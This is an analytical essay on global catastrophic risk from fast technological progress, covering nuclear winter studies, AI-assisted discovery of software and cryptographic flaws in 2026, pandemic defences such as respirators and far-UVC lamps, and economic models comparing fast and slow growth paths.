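Countries have not always built as many nuclear warheads as they could. The world had about 70,000 in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 today, although its economy is far larger. But some restraints are weakening. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor in prospect (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026, *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*). Cheap missile defences of the kind Pimpale imagines would also give rivals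 a reason to build more warheads.

Whether a nuclear war with today's arsenals would be a global catastrophe depends largely on its effect on the climate. In the simulation behind Robock and colleagues' highest estimate, 4,400 warheads explode over cities in the United States, Russia and other countries and directly kill 360 million people, about 4% of humanity. The other deaths would come from nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities rises into the stratosphere, blocks sunlight and ruins harvests for years.

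Robock and colleagues estimate that 150 million tonnes of soot from such a war would cause about 6 billion deaths from famine. A war between India and Pakistan that put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere would cut world production of the four main crops by about 12% in the first year. Robock and colleagues think famine after smaller nuclear wars could threaten 1 to 2 billion people.

These death tolls depend on what survivors do as well as on the weather. Robock and colleagues assume that international food trade stops and that each country feeds as many people as it can, leaving the rest to starve. In the simulations they draw on, even 47 million tonnes of soot would leave enough food for everybody if people ate the crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing and shared food equally around the world. That would take extraordinary cooperation after a nuclear war. But the estimates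 also leave out lost fertiliser, ruined transport and radioactive fallout, which would raise the death tolls.

Reisner and colleagues (2018) reached a very different result in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*. They worked at Los Alamos, an American laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, and simulated a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty small bombs. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not much less than in the earlier studies. But nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain soon washes soot out of the air, and none of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. When they placed 5 million tonnes of soot higher up, they got roughly the same cooling as the earlier studies, so the two groups disagree mainly about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere.

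How high the smoke rises depends on the fires. A firestorm, in which many fires merge and draw air inwards, lifts smoke higher than a line of flame moving with the wind. Water vapour also helps smoke rise by releasing heat as it condenses, an effect the Los Alamos fire simulations left out. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020) modelled individual smoke plumes from the same hypothetical war and, according to ZME Science, found cooling of 1 to 1.5°C if dense city centres burned, but little or none if only suburbs did.

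In 2017, smoke from Canadian wildfires reached the stratosphere, where sunlight warmed it and made it rise further. Eos reports that climate models closely matched the smoke's movement, which supports one part of the nuclear winter theory. But the smoke contained less than 1% as much soot as the scenario for a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and forests burn differently from cities.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that university scientists usually find severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories usually doubt it. Ross suspects that the laboratories have an interest in the answer, because a first strike makes little sense if its smoke would starve the attacker. Many of the university scientists favour disarmament, so they have an interest too. The split is not complete, since Wagman's team worked at Livermore, another weapons laboratory.

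The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviewed the research at the request of Congress but did not endorse any of the competing findings. It did no new modelling and stressed that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the choice of targets to the harvest. It proposed 2,000 warheads as a realistic baseline for a large war, less than half the number assumed in the estimate of 6 billion deaths. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027. Nuclear winter after a large war is a serious possibility, but nobody can responsibly assign it a precise probability until researchers settle how high the smoke would rise.

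MacAskill and Moorhouse judge a catastrophic nuclear winter unlikely with today's arsenals but much more likely with arsenals many times larger. The committee's review does not justify that much confidence about today's arsenals. Their claim about larger arsenals is reasonable up to a point, but a city can burn only once, however many warheads hit it, and the National Academies note that extra smoke may have less and less effect once the sky is dark enough.

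Larger arsenals could make a nuclear war deadlier even without a nuclear winter. If direct deaths rose in proportion to the number of warheads, killing 830 million people, a tenth of humanity, would take about 10,000 warheads aimed at cities. The real number would be higher because the largest cities would be hit first, so later warheads would kill fewer people each. Today's nuclear powers have about 12,000 warheads in total, but many are in storage or aimed at military targets. With ten times as many, they could kill a tenth of humanity with blast and fire alone.

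### Inventions nobody has thought of

A list of future weapons written in 1925 would have included better aircraft, submarines and poison gas, all familiar from the First World War. H. G. Wells had put atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, but physicists did not discover the neutron until 1932 or fission until 1938, so nobody in 1925 could have explained how to build one. Most weapons of the following century improved on familiar kinds, but the one that most increased humanity's power to destroy itself depended on physics that had not been discovered in 1925. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the explosive power in the world's arsenals grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s.

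This record contains a single case, which is too few for a precise forecast. If leaps occur independently and a century of research brings one on average, the chance of at least one in the next century's worth of research is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. But the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 leaps per century, so the chance could be anywhere from 2.5% to 99.6%. The next century of research may also differ greatly from the last.

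A new leap in destructive power would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and their only use in war killed perhaps 200,000 people, far fewer than died in the same war from bullets, ordinary bombs, hunger and murder. If each new weapon of this importance had an independent 5% chance of causing a global catastrophe, which is a guess, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be between roughly 0.1% and 24%, depending on how many such weapons are likely to be invented.

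The possibility of unknown weapons does not by itself justify a high estimate of the risk, because there may also be unknown vaccines, detectors and ways of verifying treaties, and nobody knows which would arrive first. An estimate close to zero is not justified either. A forecaster in 1925 who counted only the weapons that engineers knew how to build would have missed the most important one, the nuclear bomb. If AI did a century of research in a decade, forecasters would have less time to notice such an omission.

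Technologies that are not weapons could also be dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth, waste heat alone would warm the planet by tens of degrees. That output would be about 5,000 times humanity's present energy use, or a little over twelve doublings.

Surveys don't provide an estimate of the danger from unknown weapons either. Martin reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2019 gave a median of 20% to scenarios outside the five that the survey named. The scenarios they described included failing infrastructure and the slow erosion of human values, so the 20% is not an estimate of that danger. Their median confidence in their answers was 2 out of 7.

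## Whether defence can keep up with attack

A dangerous invention causes a catastrophe only if defences fail. The offence-defence balance compares how cheaply and quickly attackers can do harm with the cost of preventing it. Strategists often express it as a ratio of spending. If an attacking army must cost at least $3 million to defeat a defending army that costs $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. But that ratio may change when both sides spend more, and a technology explosion would greatly increase what both could do.

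*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models ground invasions and cyberattacks in which both sides' efforts grow together. In both models, growth helps the attacker while effort is low and helps the defender once effort is high enough.

### A program with ten holes

Suppose a program has ten security flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them separately. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender hasn't found. If there are *N* flaws, and the attacker finds *A* and the defender *D*, the expected number the attacker can use is

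*A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*.

When attacker and defender both search harder for flaws in a system, this helps the attacker at first and the defender later. If the system has ten flaws and each side finds one, they have probably found different ones, so the attacker can expect to have 0.9 usable flaws. If each side finds five, the defender has already closed about half of the attacker's five, which leaves 2.5. If each side finds all ten, the attacker has none left to use.

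In the formula, a flaw counts as closed once the defender finds it, but each website's owner still has to install the fix. The last two columns of the table extend the example to show an average site when only some owners install it.

| Flaws found by each side | Usable if every site installs fixes | If 70% of sites do | If 30% of sites do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
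| 5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

If fewer than half the sites install fixes, the attacker's position keeps improving up to the tenth flaw. The favourable outcome in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model therefore depends on distributing fixes as well as finding flaws.

To catch up, defenders must also find flaws faster than programmers and their tools add them, and AI now writes a great deal of new software. However, Garfinkel and Dafoe show that defenders do better when both sides tend to find the same flaws, which seems likely if both use similar AI models.

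Defence eventually wins only where it can cover every point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it can do so against missiles, where doubling both missiles and interceptors doubles the number of missiles that get through. They think it might against drone swarms, and they leave pathogens to future work.

Some writers find it reassuring that death rates from war show no clear long-run trend despite enormous changes in weapons. Cullen O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, replies that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance between attack and defence. For example, nobody can reliably stop nuclear weapons, yet they have killed few people since 1945 because governments fear retaliation. A small group planning to release a pathogen might not have that fear.

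### The PHP emergency

The first large test came in computer security in 2026. In August a security firm called Calif, working with an OpenAI model, found a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. The flaw could let outsiders take control of a server. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a team at Google-owned Wiz, also using AI, independently found the same flaw and a related one some weeks later. PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes on 21 October.

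OpenAI presented the discovery as proof that AI can find such flaws before criminals do. Calif was more cautious. It had used only generally available models, and it said that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model.

Two teams found the same flaws within weeks, an overlap that should favour defenders, but attackers could have used similar models in those weeks too. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon detected an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the fixes. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

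Repair was delayed as well as discovery. According to Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, had known about one of the flaws since 2024, but the maintainers could not agree on a fix. Whittaker adds that the foundation receives more and more bug reports but has about the same number of contributors. Using AI to find flaws faster does little good if nobody has time to repair them.

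The fixes spread quickly where a few companies control many servers. The maintainers quietly gave them to the largest web hosts before the public release, and Whittaker credits this with helping to prevent a wave of break-ins. Large hosts also acted quickly in an earlier emergency with no known connection to AI, when attackers exploited a flaw in cPanel, a tool for managing websites. The number of hijacked addresses attacking other computers fell from 44,000 to 3,540 in three days as the big providers installed the fix, according to webhosting.today (2026).

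The remaining sites are much harder to protect. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that PHP 8.1 and older versions get no official fix. A year before the emergency, up to 55% of the PHP sites among the million most popular websites were running versions that no longer received security updates, according to HackerTarget's *PHP End of Life (a reminder)*. Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* studied sites that used WordPress, a popular publishing program, and found that only about 30% had a current PHP update. If PHP fixes never spread further than that, the last column of the table would apply.

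### Who was harmed

By the afternoon of 26 October, researchers had recorded more than 50,000 attempts to exploit the PHP flaws, from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. The only confirmed successes were against decoy servers that a researcher had made easy to attack, SC Media UK reports in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Another security company had linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP but withdrew the statement.

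Luck played a part because the flaws, as Whittaker notes, were hard to exploit. The damage may also have grown later. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) carried a headline on 4 November describing an exploit that "ravages servers". A month later, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced an emergency or overreacted.

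Cyberattacks as a whole became more common. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. The centre said good security practice would have stopped nearly all those it had seen, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026). In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, November 2026). The daily rate was roughly eight times higher in October, though nobody knows how much of the increase AI caused.

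Defensive measures also caused some disruption. Organisations followed advice from British and European authorities to take websites offline while they waited for the PHP fixes. According to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (Associated Press, November 2026), the US director of national intelligence attributed a November outage at the National Security Agency (NSA) to hurried patching of flaws that AI had found.

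None of these reports mentions a death. Cyberattacks can kill indirectly. In 2024, criminals disabled a company that processed blood tests for London hospitals, and one of the hospital trusts later said that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. But even a very bad year for computer security would kill far fewer than a tenth of humanity. The 2026 attacks are better evidence about how fast attackers and defenders adapt than about how many people might die.

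### When a fix takes years

Some computer security flaws, especially those in the mathematics of encryption, have no quick fix. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that one of its models, working with a single researcher, had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that even quantum computers should be unable to forge. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the weakness. The attack took 60 hours of work and about $100,000 in computing, and effectively halved the scheme's key strength. Halving the strength of a 128-bit scheme would reduce the work needed to break it from 2^128 steps, far beyond any computer, to 2^64, which a well-funded government could manage.

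HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026). AI clearly helped the defence here, because the flaw was found before anyone was using HAWK and nobody had to replace it.

A similar flaw in a widely used scheme would be much worse. The American standards agency began looking for quantum-resistant schemes in 2016, published its first standards in 2024 and has proposed retiring the older schemes by 2035. Switching to a better scheme would also not protect encrypted messages that an enemy had already recorded.

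In a dispute that broke out in December, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (Digg, December 2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) said these posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies announced no pause, but they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

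*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, also opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The PHP case supports this, since two teams found the same flaws within weeks. A pause would help only if rivals were unlikely to find a weakness before defenders could replace the scheme, which might take a decade. Secrecy about the details is easier to justify, because it can delay attackers while defenders keep working. The NSA also has mixed motives, since its job is both to protect American codes and to break foreign ones.

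### Biology has no quick patch

Biology's closest equivalent to a software patch is a vaccine, which companies must develop, test and manufacture before health workers can give it to billions of people. There are far too many possible pathogens to prepare a vaccine for each. By Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasoning, a defence that deals with one pathogen at a time can never cover every point of attack.

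But pathogens have only a few ways to reach people, and the fastest pandemics spread mainly through the air. Respirators and cleaner air block that route even when nobody has identified the pathogen. These defences can stop an epidemic without being perfect. If each case would otherwise infect three people, measures that together block a fraction *b* of transmission reduce that number to 3 × (1 − *b*). Blocking two thirds leaves one new case for every old one, and blocking more makes the epidemic shrink.

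Small differences near that threshold have large effects. Starting from 1,000 cases, blocking 60% of transmission leaves 1.2 new infections per case and about 6,200 cases in the tenth round, while blocking 70% leaves 0.9 new infections per case and about 350 cases. Several weak measures can together pass the threshold. If respirators prevented 40% of infections, cleaner air prevented 40% of the rest, and isolating the sick prevented 20% of what remained, each case would infect only 0.86 others. More contagious diseases have higher thresholds. A measles case can infect about 15 people where nobody is immune, so 93% of transmission would have to be blocked.

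In 2020 Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence, but Britain and the United States did not authorise the first vaccine to complete large trials, from Pfizer and BioNTech, until December. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a key American advisory meeting took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance, a notice period that AI could not have shortened.

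CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine research, wants to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a pathogen. If each round of infection took five days, a disease could go through 20 rounds in that time. If each case led to three more, a single case would lead to about 3.5 billion cases in the 20th round alone, unless immunity and caution slowed the spread first. If measures other than vaccines held each case to an average of 1.2 new infections, the 20th round would have about 38 cases. Even with a vaccine in 100 days, people would therefore need other ways to slow the disease while they waited.

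A well-fitted N95 respirator filters out at least 95% of test particles. Reusable rubber respirators can filter at least as well and last for years. At an assumed $30 each, 50 million of them for essential workers would cost $1.5 billion. Governments would have to buy them in advance, because everybody wants them at once in a pandemic, as hospitals discovered in 2020. Workers can't wear them while eating or sleeping, and their families would need protection too.

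Far-ultraviolet lamps, with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, kill microbes in the air, and their light barely penetrates human skin. *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (Eadie et al., 2022) reports that five lamps reduced the amount of live bacteria in the air by 98.4%. There is much less evidence from ordinary buildings, and the lamps produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs. At an assumed $1,000 per room, equipping 10 million rooms would cost $10 billion, and manufacturers would probably need years to supply the lamps. Once installed, though, the lamps would require almost no effort from the people they protected.

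**Detection.** If each infected person infects three others after five days, detecting an outbreak 15 days earlier would mean 27 times fewer new cases when the response began. *Threat Net* (Sharma and colleagues, 2022) proposes sequencing genetic material from patients in American emergency departments. It estimates that a network serving 30% of the population would cost $400–800 million a year and have a 95% chance of detecting a new virus similar to the one that causes Covid-19 after 79 infections. Hospitals would be much slower to notice a virus that took years to cause symptoms, as HIV does, so some researchers want to sequence sewage as well.

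**DNA screening.** Companies that make DNA to order can check customers and compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences. The screening programs can be patched when someone finds a weakness. Microsoft researchers found that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that these programs often missed them (Wittmann and colleagues, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, 2025). They told the programs' developers in confidence, and most released updates before the paper was published. The updated programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. However, people can still order from companies that don't screen.

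These sums are small compared with the cost of a pandemic. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American group of former officials, estimated in *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2021) that technology to end the threat of pandemics would cost about $10 billion a year for a decade. The International Monetary Fund put the output lost to Covid-19 by 2024 at about $13.8 trillion, about 138 times the ten-year total. The main obstacle is that governments must spend the money before they know whether they will need the defences.

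### Building defences first

Such proposals are the protective half of the differential technological development that Bostrom recommends. *Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) distinguishes technologies that make a risky invention safer, those that defend against it, and those that replace it with something less dangerous. RNA vaccines, for example, can replace some that require growing large quantities of live virus.

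The strategy requires knowing in advance which inventions are protective, which is often unclear. The AI models that found the PHP flaws could help attackers as well as defenders, and a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Respirators and clean air are easier to classify because they do very little to help anyone make a pathogen.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made the idea more political in *My techno-optimism* (2023). His "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, favours technologies that let people protect themselves without relying on a powerful central authority. His examples include cleaner indoor air, better vaccines and more secure software. Good enough defences would reduce the need for the kind of mass surveillance that Bostrom considered. But in *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin acknowledged that defences might not be ready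 in time. As a last resort, he suggested having the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because knowledge of how to build it spreads and enforcement would require worldwide cooperation. Restricting access would also concentrate power and make everyone depend on a few companies' safeguards. A user's intentions are often unclear from their request to a model. For example, an email that persuades people to click on a link might be advertising or fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences where attacks happen, for example through email filters, software updates and checks at DNA synthesis companies.

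The PHP case mostly supports them. Calif found the flaw with a model that anybody could use, so tighter restrictions might have kept the model from defenders as well as attackers. But resilience works best when people can repair damage and learn from it, as when a company restores its website from a backup. A pandemic can kill millions of people before anyone has learned much.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends combining the two approaches. Governments would delay or restrict access to capabilities that mainly help attackers while they strengthened defences, and would not use resilience as an excuse to ignore preventable dangers. This makes more sense in biology than in most of computer security, because putting lamps in millions of rooms would take years, whereas two months was long enough to prepare the PHP fixes. Restrictions are most useful if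 somebody builds the defences in the meantime, and the PHP Foundation's shortage of staff suggests that this won't happen automatically. Companies can use PHP free and leave others to pay for its security, and a landlord who installs cleaner air pays for benefits that go partly to strangers.

The most common objection is that defenders must protect everyone while an attacker needs only one gap. This is largely true of DNA screening, because one careless supplier may be all an attacker needs. It is less true of websites, where a break-in at one site usually leaves most others unharmed. In an epidemic, protection can stop the spread without reaching everyone, provided the people it misses are spread evenly through the population. Suppose 80% of people have protection that prevents 90% of their infections. If everybody mixes evenly, this blocks 72% of transmission, and a disease that would otherwise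 infect three people per case dies out.

People do not mix evenly, however, and the unprotected would probably live near one another. At the end of 2021, a year after the first Covid-19 vaccines, fewer than one person in ten in low-income countries had received a dose. If the unprotected 20%, about 1.66 billion people, mixed mainly among themselves, each case among them would still infect about three others. Even if the defence worked for everyone who had it, a disease that infected nearly all of the unprotected and killed half would cause nearly 830 million deaths, a tenth of humanity.

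## Whether a faster path is more dangerous than a slower one

Some defences take years to build, which is a reason to want more time, but delay also has drawbacks. Even if new technology is dangerous, getting it quickly may not be worse than getting it slowly. A person could believe that the next century's inventions will include terrible weapons and still prefer to get all of those inventions within ten years, if the world is dangerous now and some of the other inventions would make it safer.

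Speed affects two kinds of risk differently. State risk builds up with every year spent in a dangerous condition, such as a world with 12,000 nuclear warheads and poor defences against pandemics. Transition risk comes once with each dangerous change, such as the first test of a new kind of weapon. Bostrom drew this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares them to the dangers of climbing a mountain, where each day spent high up carries a risk and so does each stretch climbed. A faster climber spends fewer days on the mountain but may slip more often.

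### A worked comparison

Suppose the world faces a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe that ends after 100 years on a slow path and after 10 on a fast one. Both paths include the same twenty dangerous inventions. The chance that people mishandle any one invention and cause a catastrophe is 0.5% on the slow path and 2% on the fast path, where they have less time to prepare.

| Source of risk | Slow path | Fast path |
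|---|---|---|
| Years in the dangerous condition | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| Twenty inventions | 9.5% | 33% |
| Chance of at least one catastrophe | 18% | 34% |

These inputs are invented, and different ones could reverse the result. The fast path is safer if its chance of mishandling an invention is below about 0.95%, nearly double the slow path's chance. Even if that chance is 2%, the fast path is safer if the present condition carries a yearly risk above about 0.34%.

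The comparison assumes that technology ends the dangerous condition. If ending it instead requires a treaty or political change that takes 100 years on either path, the fast path saves no time. Its total risk is then about 40%, and any increase in mishandling makes it more dangerous than the slow path.

The answer also depends on how far ahead people look. If haste raised the chance of mishandling only to 0.9%, the fast path would be slightly safer overall, with a total risk of about 17%. But all of that risk would fall in the first decade, when the slow path's risk is about 2%.

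### Growth that buys safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that speeding up technology as a whole usually lowers total risk. They count only existential catastrophes, meaning extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. Their results therefore don't directly apply to a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and leaves the rest to recover.

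They begin with pure state risk. Let *A* be the level of technology, δ(*A*) the yearly risk at that level, and *v*(*A*) the speed at which technology passes through it. The accumulated risk is

*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) ÷ *v*(*A*) d*A*,

and the chance of surviving for ever is e^(−*X*). Doubling the speed halves the time spent at every level, and so halves *X*. If the yearly risk never falls far enough for *X* to be finite, catastrophe is certain sooner or later, and going faster can't make it any more certain. Stopping would not help, because the world would then face the same yearly risk for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning to 1924, which may have been a safer year, and having to live through the nuclear standoffs of the following century again. If people did this often enough, they would presumably have a nuclear war.

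Nothing in this argument implies that the yearly risk will fall, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a reason to expect it. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk first rises with technology and then falls, a pattern called an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve for pollution. In their main model, the risk falls fast enough to make long-run survival possible only if γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is above 1. They set γ to 1.5, a typical estimate in economics.

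In one simulation, the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1% today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by only 0.7 percentage points. If the leap carried a one-off risk of more than about 1.1%, it would lower the chance of survival overall.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also model transition risk, with the yearly risk proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. The accumulated risk of making the same technological progress is then proportional to speed^(ζ − 1). Speed therefore makes no difference if ζ is 1, while going ten times faster makes the accumulated risk ten times larger if ζ is 2. The worked comparison implies a ζ of about 1.6, and the two paths would be equally dangerous at about 1.3, but nobody has measured ζ.

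Good policy would make faster technological progress safer. With the values in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a brief acceleration after society has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety would lower transition risk as long as ζ was below 5. But they warn that their formula makes acceleration look safer than it is, because it assumes that one safety measure can cover every experiment under way. That is true of monitoring sewage for new diseases, but protective equipment has to be bought for each laboratory.

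A later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, takes this to mean that caution should never involve braking. That doesn't follow, because a speed can be above zero and still be far below a century of progress in a decade. Suppose that in the worked comparison the chance of mishandling rises smoothly with speed:

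| Speed relative to the slow path | Years in the dangerous condition | Chance of mishandling each invention | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 0.33% | 23% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.5% | 18.1% |
| 1.4 | 71 | 0.61% | 17.7% |
| 2 | 50 | 0.76% | 18.3% |
| 5 | 20 | 1.3% | 25% |
| 10 | 10 | 2% | 34% |

The safest speed here is about 1.4 times that of the slow path. Halving the slow path's speed is more dangerous than doubling it, but going ten times faster is more dangerous than either.

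The argument that wealth buys safety also holds only if people spend the wealth on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could overturn their result, and give an example in which protection improves on a fixed timetable. Technology multiplies the yearly risk by (1 + *t*)^*k* after *t* years, while protection divides it by (1 + *t*)². The chance of surviving for ever is 14% if *k* is 0.5, but catastrophe is eventually certain if faster progress raises *k* to 1.5.

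In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on an early draft objected that governments, however rich, build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered. This objection is serious for destabilising technologies, because a rich country may want safety more than a poor one and still seek it by building more missiles. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that if people fix the values of powerful AI systems before recognising the danger from growth, the systems may underestimate that danger and take no precautions.

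### How much risk growth is worth

Even if speed adds to the risk, people might accept the extra risk in exchange for the benefits. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much existential risk faster growth would justify. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% risk of human extinction. Jones admits that he made up the risk figure.

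People should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth more than 10 years of consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. For an average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a year of consumption about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. The ratio rises as consumption grows, at a rate that depends on γ.

| γ | Years of using the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk accepted |
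|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times higher | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% higher | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% higher | 2% |

If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the limit would be 5 years of consumption, which is already below 6, so people should not use the AI at all.

In a second model, the whole risk of extinction comes at once. With γ at 2, people should accept a 4.9% risk to get 10% growth, but only a 7.1% risk even for infinite consumption, because the benefit they get from consumption has an upper limit. If AI also lengthened lives by halving the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, the acceptable risk for 10% growth would rise to 29%.

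This last result holds only if the alternative is never getting the medicine. At a constant death rate of 1% a year, a person can expect to live another 100 years, and at 0.5% another 200. Somebody who cared only about years of life would therefore accept up to a 50% risk of immediate death to get the lower rate now rather than never. If they could get it safely in ten years, their life expectancy would be about 190 years, and they would accept a risk of only about 5% to avoid the wait. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until the risk can be reduced, but his models don't include this option. In his models, the certain death of a tenth of humanity also counts as no better than a 10% chance of extinction, which many people would reject.

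A later paper by Jones, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), finds that in most scenarios it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI, even if future generations count for nothing. For the whole world, that would be more than $1 trillion a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, though they think this leaves out a great deal, such as the cost of regulation. Even if the true figure were a hundred times higher, it would be about 1% of what Jones's result implies, so governments are not yet behaving like the planner in the growth model.

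### Decisions that can't be hurried

That planner also adjusts safety policy as soon as technology changes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses its compressed century to show why real governments might not. In the 31-hour version of the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and adviser, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

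The example exaggerates how much shorter crises would become. Soviet ships would still have needed weeks to reach Cuba, and a crisis in which people set the pace might still last 13 days. But if technology moved ten times faster, weapons would advance as much in those 13 days as they historically did in about four months, and as much in one presidential term as they did in 40 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer another version that captures this better, in which technology keeps its historical pace but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

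They expect fast progress to raise the yearly risk, but they do not claim it would be worse overall, because the risk would last for less time. In the worked comparison, the yearly risk averages about 0.2% on the slow path and 4% on the fast one, which takes a tenth of the time. The accumulated risk is therefore twice as high on the fast path, but it would have been half as high if the yearly risk had risen only fivefold. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the same trade-off, in which growth may raise the yearly risk but leave fewer risky years.

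A common reply is that superintelligence would make up for slow human decisions, because AI systems that pursued the goals people gave them could invent defences and advise governments. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for dangers that come late, such as nanotechnology, but they think some destructive technologies could arrive before an AI that is both trustworthy and able to deal with them. Officials might also be slow to use such an AI because of procurement rules, worries about confidentiality or a dislike of its advice. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, however good the advice is.

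The order in which inventions arrive can therefore matter more than the speed. Suppose that on the slow path, engineers invent a lamp in year 15 that makes indoor air safe, and somebody discovers an easy recipe for a deadly airborne virus in year 25. If installing the lamps everywhere takes ten years, they are ready just in time. Now suppose that research runs ten times faster but installation does not. The lamp is invented after 1.5 years and the recipe is discovered after 2.5, but the lamps are not all in place until 11.5 years have passed. The faster research alone leaves the world exposed for nine years.

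### Whether small disasters would give warning

People often become careful only after something has gone wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct communications link about eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than ten months after it. If smaller disasters usually come before larger ones, they might prompt governments to act in time.

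Smaller catastrophes would probably come first. Shovelain and Turchin cite an estimate that they are two or three times as likely as larger ones, which would give a 67–75% chance that the first catastrophe would be small. If instead the chance of an event falls with the square root of its death toll, the first event to kill at least 100,000 people would have about a 99% chance of killing fewer than 830 million.

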